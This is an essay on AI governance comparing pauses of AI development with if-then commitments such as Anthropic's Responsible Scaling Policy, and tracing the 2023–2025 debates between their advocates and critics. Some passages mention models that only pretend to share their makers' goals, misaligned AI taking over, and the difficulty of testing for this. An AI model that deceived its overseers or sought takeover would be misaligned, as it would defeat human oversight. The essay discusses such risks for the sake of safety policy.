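# If-then commitments as a politically feasible alternative to pausing AI development

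## What a pause and an if-then commitment are

Pauses and if-then commitments have been competing proposals for holding back dangerous AI since 2023. A pause halts the training or deployment of more capable AI models, whether or not any model has failed a danger test. An if-then commitment, also called a conditional commitment, is a promise or rule that if tests show a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place or delay its work. Defenders of if-then commitments have argued that companies and governments could accept them even where they would not accept a pause.

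### The 2023 letter and the kinds of pause

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It asked all AI labs to stop immediately, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Other AI research could continue. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols strict enough to make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 31,000 people signed, and the institute's newsletter listed the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the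 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among them.

The request tied the pause to a date and capped new models at the level of a product already on the market, regardless of what the next models could do. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, objected in *Time* that six months would fix nothing. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs.

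That September, an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab sorted such proposals into three kinds in *Aim for conditional pauses*, an essay for an online *AI Pause Debate*. An unconditional temporary pause bans models above some level of computing power, and regulators lower that level over time because dangerous systems become cheaper to build. The pause ends when another regime replaces it, or when the level is so low that somebody breaks the law. An unconditional permanent pause also covers research on model designs, training methods and chips. Under a conditional pause, developers continue until standard tests show that a model has reached a set level of risk, with some room for error. They must then stop, and may resume only after giving enough evidence that the danger will not arise. The researcher's example of a stopping point was a model that could do 80 percent of the subtasks involved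 in replicating itself, with 80 percent reliability.

In his Astral Codex Ten summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander used "surgical pause" to mean a halt timed for just before dangerous AI arrives. He reported that the organizers could find nobody to argue for the simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter.

An unconditional pause may still have conditions for ending it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Developers would have to meet both conditions before going ahead, whereas under an if-then commitment they can continue unless there is evidence of danger or that danger is near.

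### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, broke one down into its parts in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His example concerns a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, needs a definition of the novice and of success. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its interactive advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Company policies at the time used looser phrases, such as "significantly enabling a non-expert".

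*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for deciding which dangers suit if-then commitments. The threat must be plausible and potentially enormous. Karnofsky's rough guide is a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The capability should also be one that might emerge fairly soon. Finally, the safeguards must be hard to build, because if they are quick and cheap, a developer can adopt them now. His six candidates cover basic and advanced chemical and biological weapons, two kinds of cyberattack capability, mass persuasion, and the automation of AI research.

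A capability evaluation tests whether a model has the dangerous ability or is close to having it. The ideal experiment for the weapons example, which nobody can run, would give the model to one group of novices, withhold it from another, and compare their success. Evaluators can approximate this with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive, so most evaluations in 2024 were much simpler, often sets of questions about biology or chemistry. These tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well might be dangerous or might only be good at answering questions. Karnofsky therefore wanted developers to prepare "limit evals", the hardest tests they could run in practice. He argued that once a model passed those, developers should assume a strong possibility that it had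 the capability.

Because tests are imprecise and models improve between them, a commitment also needs a safety margin, so that tests give a warning before a model reaches the level of real concern. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, promised to test each time "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. Anthropic aimed to set the warning threshold at one sixth of the level of real concern. If that level is 600 units, the warning threshold is 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests again at 396, which is past the threshold but still below 600.

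Setting a sixfold buffer assumes that someone can tell from a test score how far a model is from being dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques and that it had relied on rough estimates in one domain. It dropped the sixfold figure from its policy.

The safeguards in Karnofsky's example cover two ways of getting dangerous advice from the model. The first is to ask for it through the ordinary product, where even a determined user must reliably fail. Developers train models to refuse, monitor users' requests, and then ask a "red team" of testers to try to get past these protections. The second is to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, so the weights must be stored securely enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to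 get them.

The delay is what turns a plan for better safeguards into a commitment. If the safeguards are late, the model waits.

### What happens below, near and above the threshold

For a model well below the threshold, the commitment requires little more than continued testing. The developer can keep training and releasing as before, with whatever other precautions it takes. Anthropic's first policy required a new test after each fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch improvements from better tools and fine-tuning.

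If a model set off one of Anthropic's warning tests, a sign that it might be near the danger threshold, the company was to switch on stronger protections and continue training. If those protections did not yet exist, it was to stop training and investigate. Anthropic could resume if the warning proved overcautious, after writing better tests and amending the policy through a formal process that included board approval. If the model really was close to the threshold, training stayed on hold until the protections were in place. When a model already on sale proved more capable than its tests had suggested, Anthropic was to stop giving new customers access to it and urgently check existing uses.

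A developer may still sell a model above the threshold if both kinds of safeguard work. If they do not, the first proposals differ somewhat in strictness. Karnofsky says the developer should not deploy the model or even store it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a general proposal from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, treats the two failures separately. A developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even internally. One that cannot prevent theft must protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models of that kind until its security improves. Anthropic promised to lock down the weights immediately and convene senior executives to decide whether the danger called for deleting them.

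A conditional commitment can lead to a very long halt. METR gave the example of AI that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so reach that point quickly. Adequate safeguards might then require major scientific advances whose timing can't be predicted, and a developer might commit to stopping indefinitely.

### The first commitments and the AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal a week later. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with the broader framework behind its policy. Both used the term "responsible scaling policy" (RSP) for a developer's published set of if-then commitments. OpenAI published a similar document in December 2023 and Google DeepMind did so in 2024, both under other names, and the general term is now "frontier safety framework".

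The Anthropic document covers catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with requirements for possessing a model and further requirements for using it.

| Level in 2023 | Capability | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | None |
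| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to use or no better than a search engine | Security against opportunistic attackers, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security that should stop non-state attackers and make theft expensive for states; no deployment until expert red teams fail to extract catastrophic help |
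| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | A promise to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, and thought the next generation might reach ASL-3.

Anthropic modelled the scheme on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic itself identified a weakness in the comparison, which is that the top biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs describe systems nobody has built. A laboratory also usually knows which organism it is about to handle, whereas an AI developer has to train a model, at least in part, before it can test what the model can do. This is why so much of the 2023 document concerns intervals and buffers.

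Anthropic has since loosened the scheme. In October 2024 it stopped using ASL as a label for models and kept it for groups of safeguards. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the levels only to describe the protections around existing models, because the company had found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

The 2023 policy was also a unilateral commitment, one that a developer keeps whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward imminent global catastrophe. METR had suggested a broader exception, under which a developer could continue if rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other remedies, provided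 it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the unilateral promise. It now commits to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a clear lead or when they all have strong safety measures.

### Three claims behind the approach

The case for preferring these commitments to a pause depends on three claims, one of which is that people can agree to them without agreeing on how large the risk is. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities next year can expect the commitments to require strong safeguards then, while someone who thinks those capabilities will never arrive is agreeing to little more than running tests. METR made this argument on the condition that the evaluations were sufficiently accurate.

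Defenders also claimed that voluntary commitments could become regulation. Neither METR nor Karnofsky thought company promises would be enough. Companies would try out the tests and safeguards, outsiders would criticize them, and legislators would then have working practices to draw on. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky suggested that formal standards and outside audits would become more important after one to two years, and that practices might be mature enough to support regulation in as little as two years.

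The remaining claim is that signs that a threshold is near will appear early enough for developers to build the safeguards before the capability itself arrives. METR wrote in 2023 that nobody could be sure of designing tests that caught the early signs without constant false alarms. Karnofsky cautioned a year later that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be developed well enough to contain them. If a developer needs a year to secure its model weights, a month's warning helps little unless it is willing to stop development for the other eleven months.

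## 2023: responsible scaling policies enter the debate about a pause

If the labs had started the six-month pause as soon as the March letter called for it, the pause would have ended on 22 September 2023. Anthropic's policy and METR's general proposal both came out within a week of that date, and by mid-October AI safety researchers were arguing over whether RSPs advanced the case for a pause or undercut it. They argued mainly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people worried about catastrophic AI risk post and discuss essays. Few of them thought the danger was small, but they disagreed about what to ask of companies and governments, and about what the companies had promised.

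The main defences came from people close to the policies. Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had spent months working to get developers to adopt RSPs. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had been refining and promoting the idea, and METR credits him with much of its intellectual content. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, had helped draft the company's policy.

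### The halt the advocates would have preferred

Karnofsky wrote in late October that the world would pause AI development now if it were up to him. He estimated a 10 to 90 percent risk that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) would end up running the world, or that something similarly bad would happen, if developers built sufficiently advanced systems fairly soon and without changing course. He also saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, and he did not think anyone could have adequate protections ready in that case.

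His ideal pause was global and legally binding. It covered general improvements to AI beyond the best existing models, production of the chips most useful for large training runs, and new algorithms for the same purpose. The pause would end once it was clear how to advance AI to some further point with negligible risk of catastrophe, and it would start again before anyone went past that point. He thought the world might spend decades either paused or making small advances with a pause after each. Each advance would require a science of AI good enough to detect early signs of any capability that existing protections could not handle.

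Like an RSP, this scheme ties progress to evidence, but nobody moves until someone can show that the next step is safe.

He had not held this view a few years earlier. By 2023 he thought researchers could already learn a great deal from existing models, and that a modest increase in scale might produce a catastrophically dangerous model. Better tools and fine-tuning might also make an existing model that dangerous, so stolen weights could become more dangerous after the theft.

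Christiano also thought a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that included hardware would reduce risk further than RSPs could. He wrote that in an ideal world the safest action would probably be to stop immediately, but he found it defensible for companies to continue at the current level of risk if they had a good enough plan for noticing and reacting to an increase. Beth Barnes, who led METR, agreed with almost all of his essay. She added that if she ran the world she would not be scaling up current systems, because she saw perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that better tools and fine-tuning could overcome those systems' key limitations.

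Karnofsky was arguing against his financial interest when he called a halt the best outcome, since it would have stopped both companies. His reasons for accepting less need closer scrutiny, because a weaker measure suited the companies.

### Why they settled for less

Karnofsky feared that a campaign for a full pause would achieve only a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. Governments might ban large training runs without restricting chip production or work on algorithms, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban lapsed or someone evaded it. Badly written rules might amount to an honour system, in which the developers most worried about the risks dropped out and the rest raced ahead.

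He thought some imperfect pauses could be good. He would probably have welcomed a US law against training runs larger than those behind the best existing models, if it had broad public support and the implicit aim of waiting until science could bound the risks. He would have accepted weak enforcement, no sign of international agreement and no limits on chips, because the law would send a signal to other countries. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if it had spotty enforcement and a good chance of being overturned by the next party in power. He had little confidence in either judgement.

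Christiano was unsure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, because chips would keep accumulating, allowing rapid catch-up later, and some development would move to countries with laxer rules. A commenter answered that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical analogues for such a "hardware overhang". This is a fair challenge, but there have probably been few cases where a fast-moving technology was halted while its main input piled up, so the lack of examples is weak evidence against an overhang.

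Other researchers opposed a pause even if it could be enforced. Nora Belrose, who wrote against pausing in the *AI Pause Debate*, put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent if governments enforced a global pause. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI at 1 or 2 percent. By her estimates, an enforced pause would be a much greater danger than the alignment failure it was meant to prevent.

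Karnofsky thought it would be hard to build a large coalition for an immediate pause because people disagreed so widely about the risks. Some found them far-fetched. Others thought they were real but expected safety work to keep up, partly because researchers could learn more from better models. Still others thought they were real but small, and cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. He expected all of these people to be able to support RSPs, which he called "a robustly good compromise". He added that people could agree that certain conditions would justify a pause without ruling out others, and that they could revise the conditions once they accepted that the world should prepare for a pause at all.

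Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, had just attacked the whole approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He told Karnofsky that a compromise that had met such strong pushback could hardly be robust, and that it seemed to include only people more optimistic than Karnofsky himself. Karnofsky accepted this reading and thought that a deal with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress at the time. Another commenter cited recent polls to argue that Karnofsky was underrating public support for a halt.

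### Hubinger's claim that RSPs are better pauses

Hubinger went further than calling RSPs a compromise, arguing in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it and should campaign to have RSPs include that condition. In his view, pause advocates weren't asking for anything a company or government could act on, and nobody was willing to defend a six-month pause. An RSP specifies what triggers a halt and what ends it. People who wanted a permanent stop could push for conditions that no developer could meet.

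He described how this could go well. Labs would first commit to stop at particular capability levels, and governments would turn those commitments into binding rules. Meanwhile, researchers would work out how to check whether a developer understands its model well enough to rule out hidden dangers, such as a model that only pretends to share its makers' goals. Governments would require that check by the time models might be able to take over from humans. A lab that failed could not scale up and would have to move its money and staff into understanding its models.

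Much of Hubinger's case was political. He argued that the strictest rules would apply only to future models, and that companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than gains they already have. He also thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of companies had committed to a standard and the rest were pressing ahead without it. When he wrote, only Anthropic had published a responsible scaling policy.

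Hubinger had criticized calls for a pause as vague, and some commenters said the same of RSPs. Hubinger distinguished tests of whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried from tests of whether it would try. He believed that developers could already run the first kind, but that nobody yet knew how to run the second reliably, and that the second was the one that mattered for a model capable of takeover. He therefore wanted RSPs to include an explicit placeholder for it. One commenter proposed ending a pause when scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build human-level AI without a large risk of extinction, and wrote that a pause had to remain vague because no benchmark could yet express that condition.

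Another commenter warned that AI safety researchers might mistake what they could measure for what they needed to know, and compared them to neuroscientists who study attention. These neuroscientists publish many papers by measuring reaction times and brain activity while people look at green blocks on a screen. But over a beer, the commenter wrote, they will often admit that they basically have no idea what attention is.

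Hubinger replied that any test of understanding written in 2023 would be too easy to game, so it was better to omit the test and say so clearly. That is a sensible way to draft a policy, but it weakens his case for RSPs over a pause. For the most dangerous models, his RSP would specify when a developer must stop but not what would allow it to resume, which was his own criticism of pause advocates.

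### Disagreements about the facts

Hubinger had written that developers could measure dangerous capabilities reliably if they used fine-tuning and careful engineering. A critic strongly disagreed, arguing that people keep finding new ways to improve a model's performance, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Models also gain abilities when users connect them to tools and other software, and a developer cannot foresee every combination.

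Hubinger conceded that he had probably put it too strongly. He still thought these gains were small compared with the gains from making models bigger, and he gave the example of chain-of-thought, which he said did not help much on most tasks. Less than a year later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length in this way, and it did far better than its predecessors at mathematics and coding. The critic was closer to right on that point. Hubinger also answered that a developer can keep its strongest model in-house, or share it only with a few partners whose tools it can test. That answer has held up better, although this approach only helps while the developer is willing to limit sales.

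A second factual dispute was about how dangerous the next generation of models would be. One commenter, who defended the March letter's request as written, thought the next models were unlikely to threaten human existence, but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in computing power. A 1 percent risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, among people who do not know anyone is taking the risk.

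Hubinger said he would be very surprised if the next generation posed a substantial risk of that kind. If it did, he thought, the world had mostly lost already, because no government was close to having the rules it would need. He preferred to plan for later models. Labs could test during training as well as after it, and limit how far each new model went beyond the last one that had passed. He thought this would work unless capabilities jumped extremely abruptly.

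By the end, the two held similar positions. The commenter agreed that the conditions for ending a pause might closely resemble RSPs, but wanted a moratorium until widely acceptable RSPs were in place internationally. Hubinger would let scaling continue while labs and governments worked them out. The fact that the models after GPT-4 caused no catastrophe does not show who was right, because a catastrophe was unlikely whether the risk was 1 percent or close to zero.

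### What an RSP promised

Campos complained that RSPs left out the first step of ordinary risk management. In other dangerous industries, he wrote, a company or regulator starts by setting how much harm it will tolerate and at what probability. It then searches systematically for ways the harm could happen, estimates how likely they are, and adds precautions until the total risk falls below the limit. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years, and the rate at the best operating plants is about one in a million years.

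RSPs start from capabilities rather than from a stated limit on risk. Campos considered a threshold that a model would cross if most people with a life sciences degree could use it to make a biological weapon. Without a stated limit on the chance of mass death, he argued, nobody can say whether it would be acceptable if only 10 percent of them could. He had informally asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that a model at Anthropic's ASL-3 would cause human extinction, and reported answers above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent. But in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a published dialogue, one participant who took AI takeover seriously was not very worried about ASL-3.

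Christiano had already granted part of the complaint. He thought very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold, but that a lot of risk would remain. He wrote that it was reasonable to object that a private company imposing a 1 percent risk of extinction is not "responsible", and that the name might be wrong. Campos suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. Another critic objected more to "scaling" than to "responsible", because a responsible scaling policy, like a responsible fishing policy, presupposes that the activity will continue.

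Karnofsky answered that these were first versions and that companies revise their own policies faster than industries revise standards. Campos had anticipated this and wanted an example, from any field, of voluntary rules that became more ambitious within five years. The case he could think of was aviation, where this took decades and many crashes. Karnofsky gave a general expectation but no example.

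A numerical risk limit would have had a drawback that Campos discussed only briefly. Judging whether a developer is under the limit requires accepting someone's estimate of the risk, and estimates in this debate ranged from 1 to 90 percent. RSPs were attractive as a compromise because they replaced that estimate with a test result. Campos proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts with a range of views to assess ASL-3 models by a public method. This would have made the disagreement visible, but a developer would still have needed a rule for how to act when the panel's members disagreed.

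Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute behind the March letter, questioned the promise to stop. He wrote that the letter had asked for a pause because labs were racing to run ever larger experiments without reasonable assurances of safety. He thought the pause should last until someone had shown that the risk was gone, which might never happen. He argued that a single company that pauses "until" it believes its model is safe faces the same competitive pressures that drove it to scale up, which discourage it from pausing and encourage it to resume as soon as it can. Aguirre wanted developers to have to prove safety to an outside body before they went ahead.

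The second step of Hubinger's plan, in which governments make RSPs mandatory, would address this, but until then each company would be judging its own case. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI in the same period, addressed the competitive problem more directly by having the other developers pause as well if one found a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model. A critic suggested that labs write one policy for acting alone and a stricter one for acting together. Hubinger thought antitrust law made this impossible unless the White House granted an exemption, and someone else suggested that the labs do it anyway and fight the case in court.

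METR tried to address competition by allowing an exception for a developer whose rivals were pressing ahead dangerously, but this weakened the promise. Campos called the exception the "white knight clause" and argued that every company could use it, because every company thinks it is one of the good ones. He said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would claim that safety research needs the most advanced models, while Meta and Mistral would claim that open models prevent a concentration of power. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker form. Another critic of RSPs thought the clause was justified, given that no government was restraining everyone at once, and objected only to how advocates presented the policies.

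That critic, commenting on Hubinger's essay, feared that policymakers would hear about an ideal RSP and assume that the existing ones were like it. An ideal policy would name the tests, the scores that trigger a halt and the safeguards that follow, with evidence that all of these would work. Anthropic's policy had some concrete requirements, but the critic thought that for the most dangerous models the company was essentially asking for trust while it worked something out. A defender replied that nobody knew how to write the ideal version, and that Anthropic had at least promised to fill in the next level before reaching it. The critic thought Anthropic and METR should have told policymakers plainly that the problem was open and that they would much prefer government intervention, but did not blame them for failing to solve it. The participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*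 who was relaxed about ASL-3 called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions", and thought this was probably acceptable.

METR responded to the complaint about presentation by editing its page on RSPs on 26 October. In September it had described RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who sought moratoriums and people who thought it too early to worry. It replaced that phrase with "broad appeal" and added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. METR had also written that adopting an RSP "should be" a reliable signal that a developer would recognize danger and react properly. It changed this to say that adoption "should ideally be" a signal of how likely the developer was to do so. In a footnote, METR explained that readers had worried it would seem to be offering conditional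 pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve one globally and reliably.

The argument over the promise resumed in early 2025, when a commenter reread Hubinger's essay and judged it mostly reasonable. The commenter thought the title was wrong about voluntary RSPs, because companies were unlikely to pause alone until they reached a reasonable level of safety, but could be roughly right about RSPs enforced by international regulation. Hubinger pointed out that regulation had been part of his plan from the start. Both were correct about the essay, which called for government action but stated its claim in a title that didn't mention regulation. By 2026 Karnofsky, too, was describing the purpose of RSPs in a way that left little room for a company pausing alone.

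### Whether the compromise made a halt harder

The most hostile criticism came from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, who wanted an immediate stop. They objected on grounds of honesty as well as strategy, arguing that support for RSPs hid how many people in the field favoured stopping and so made a stop harder to get.

Judging by their own essays, the advocates did have something to hide, since Karnofsky, Christiano and Barnes all said they would halt or restrain AI development if they were in charge. Karnofsky wrote his essay after several people told him it would help if he said publicly whether he favoured a pause, and he did not want anyone to mistake his lack of campaigning for opposition. But METR's September text had placed supporters of a moratorium at one end of a spectrum and RSPs in the sensible middle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went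 further in a podcast interview on 6 October, saying he had some sympathy for people who wanted to stop but that theirs was an "extreme position" that did not make much sense to him. The charge of concealment fits early October much better than the end of the month, by which time the leading advocates had put their preferences in writing.

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue between people in the field, one speaker agreed that people who hold back their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, and she had once made a very similar complaint herself. But accusations of lying and cowardice seemed off to her, and she had become more sympathetic to people who work with government since moving to Washington.

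It is harder to say whether the compromise reduced the chance of a halt. Campos, who feared that policymakers would be misled, thought it did. He argued that whether a moratorium is realistic depends partly on what respected organizations say about it, so METR and Anthropic made one less likely each time they called it unrealistic. He expected the damage to come through legislation. Companies would push a weak version of RSPs, and policymakers, who could not easily tell it from a strong one, would welcome the news that they need not choose between safety and progress.

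Hubinger thought this reasoning treated political influence as a fixed stock that advocates must save for one decisive law. In his view, influence grows with success, as it does for American presidents who get bills through Congress, and small measures lead to larger ones. Governments find it easier to give an existing regulator more duties than to abolish it. Karnofsky expected company policies to serve as a minimum wherever there was strong political support for going further. Where there was no such support, he thought industry standards that included any conditional pauses would be a major benefit. He thought it was wrong to fight an improvement because someone might mistake it for a solution.

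These were predictions about politics, and neither side had much evidence from AI to support them. Hubinger's view fits cases in which lawmakers treat company policies as a starting point, while Campos's fits cases in which companies persuade lawmakers that the policies are enough. Christiano, who said he was no expert on policy, relied partly on his impression that people with more experience broadly expected RSPs to help regulation. He said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made effective regulation harder.

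## 2024: the case that people need not agree on the size of the risk

In September 2024 Karnofsky published his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Until then he had promoted if-then commitments mostly in private, and he now wanted to explain them to people new to the idea. He wrote that the question of whether major AI risks were imminent had become polarized, but that people could adopt a commitment without settling it. They only had to agree that certain safeguards would be needed if certain situations arose.

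Karnofsky made the same argument as METR, using his example of a model that can help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. People who expect the capability soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or never can expect few requirements beyond testing. Karnofsky thought this could be "an appealing compromise". Neither group has to persuade the other, because each can accept the deal on its own forecast.

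Karnofsky thought the same reasoning could help in the debate over open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. He suggested that people ask which capabilities would make publication too dangerous, and how to test for them, rather than keep arguing about whether open models were good or bad. He noted that representatives of Meta, then probably the best-known company publishing its weights, had said the company might not do so in every case and was working on "no-go lines".

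Karnofsky did not expect everyone to accept the compromise. Testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability, so he thought the framework was unlikely to be cautious enough for some people who believe the risks are huge and imminent. He also did not expect it to win over everyone who doubts that the costs and benefits of an innovation can be usefully weighed in advance. A year earlier, he had written that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, which put him closer to the first group than to the people in the middle he was addressing.

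The argument also allows people to disagree only about whether and when the capability will arrive. They still have to agree roughly on how much damage it would do and whether the safeguards are worth their cost. Karnofsky assumed that the benefits of the commitment in his example exceeded its costs. His appendix acknowledges that this might fail if controls on key materials, such as synthetic DNA, were tight enough to keep these weapons out of a terrorist's reach even with expert advice. Someone who trusts those controls has little reason to pay for safeguards on the model, however soon they expect the capability.

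### Two related proposals

Four months before the primer, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which had first appeared as a preprint in October 2023. Its 25 authors, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, wanted rules that would prepare governments for sudden breakthroughs and still be "politically feasible despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines". They proposed policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, with strict requirements if progress is fast and looser ones if it slows.

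"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" proposed company commitments as a stopgap until regulations were complete. It called on major AI companies to publish detailed if-then commitments and let outsiders scrutinize them, and on regulators to draw on the best ones in writing standards for all companies. It also said governments should prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared before protections were adequate.

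Bengio and colleagues also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. A developer would have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its plans keep the risk within acceptable limits, as companies already do in aviation and medical devices. The group thought this was politically viable for much the same reason Karnofsky gave for if-then commitments. Less capable systems are easier to show to be safe, so people who expect slow progress can expect the burden to be light.

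The other proposal came from researchers who were more worried about premature regulation. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) responded to the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard, and that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. But they also called for a blueprint that would match potential conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, with possible policy responses. People who disagreed about how much AI would raise the likelihood of large cyberattacks could still make progress on what to do about them.

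Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that this closely resembled an if-then commitment. It called the approach "worldview-agnostic", because companies would only have to make a plan and test their models until there was evidence that a rule was needed. If the dangerous capabilities never appeared, development could continue unhindered. The newsletter was warier of the popular phrase "evidence-based", since many people who used it opposed SB 1047. It suggested that anyone who demanded evidence but would not say what would be enough might simply want to prevent regulation.

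Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed both proposals, which are partly compatible. Both can lead to strict rules if tests clearly show that a model is dangerous, but they differ when the evidence is partial. Bengio and colleagues would then restrict a developer that could not show its model was safe, while Bommasani and colleagues would want stronger evidence of danger before adopting a highly committal rule.

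Bommasani and colleagues set four milestones for the field: a list of risks, research on how much AI adds to each of them, a list of possible policies, and finally the blueprint. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) described the milestones as extremely easy to agree with but too vague to work with. It added that the proposal called for model evaluations, incident reporting and a registry of models without giving regulators any particular role in them. A follow-up in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks for which evidence is only partial and experts make very different predictions. It suggested that policymakers respond to such disagreement by speeding up the gathering of evidence. This is sensible advice for reducing the disagreement, but the blueprint was attractive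 because it let policymakers plan a response while experts still disagreed.

### Contingent contracts

Negotiators have long used agreements of this kind, called contingent contracts, which set out what each party will do under different outcomes so that the parties need not agree on which outcome is likely. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, gives the example of a builder who promises to finish a room in two months and a customer who doubts it. The customer offers a 5 percent bonus if the room is ready on time and demands a 5 percent penalty if it is late. The builder expects to collect the bonus and the customer expects the penalty to make up for the delay, so their disagreement is part of why both like the deal.

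In *Speculative Contracts*, the economists Eliaz and Spiegler treat such contracts as bets between people who start with different beliefs. In one of their examples, an employer learns how optimistic a worker is by offering a choice between a fixed wage and a share of the profits. A strict if-then commitment might similarly reveal what a developer believes. If a company claims that dangerous capabilities are decades away, it gives up little by promising strong safeguards for when they arrive. A refusal would suggest that the company doubts its forecast, though it might also mean the company expects the tests to give false alarms.

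The builder's contract is easier to check and enforce than an AI developer's promise. Anyone can see whether the room is finished, and the customer can go to court if the builder refuses to pay. The Program on Negotiation also warns that the other party may know more. This is a serious problem in AI, because a developer usually sees what its new model can do before the public or a government does.

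### Agreement without shared reasons

The law professor Cass Sunstein described a related idea from legal theory in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People in legal disputes settle on a particular result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. Sunstein wrote that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, judges who hold incompatible theories of punishment may still agree that a particular prison sentence was too long.

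Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied this to AI policy three years before Karnofsky's primer. They wanted people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people worried about much more advanced AI to support the same policies for different reasons. They thought such agreements suited cases where action was urgent and nobody was likely to resolve the underlying dispute soon. They cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent.

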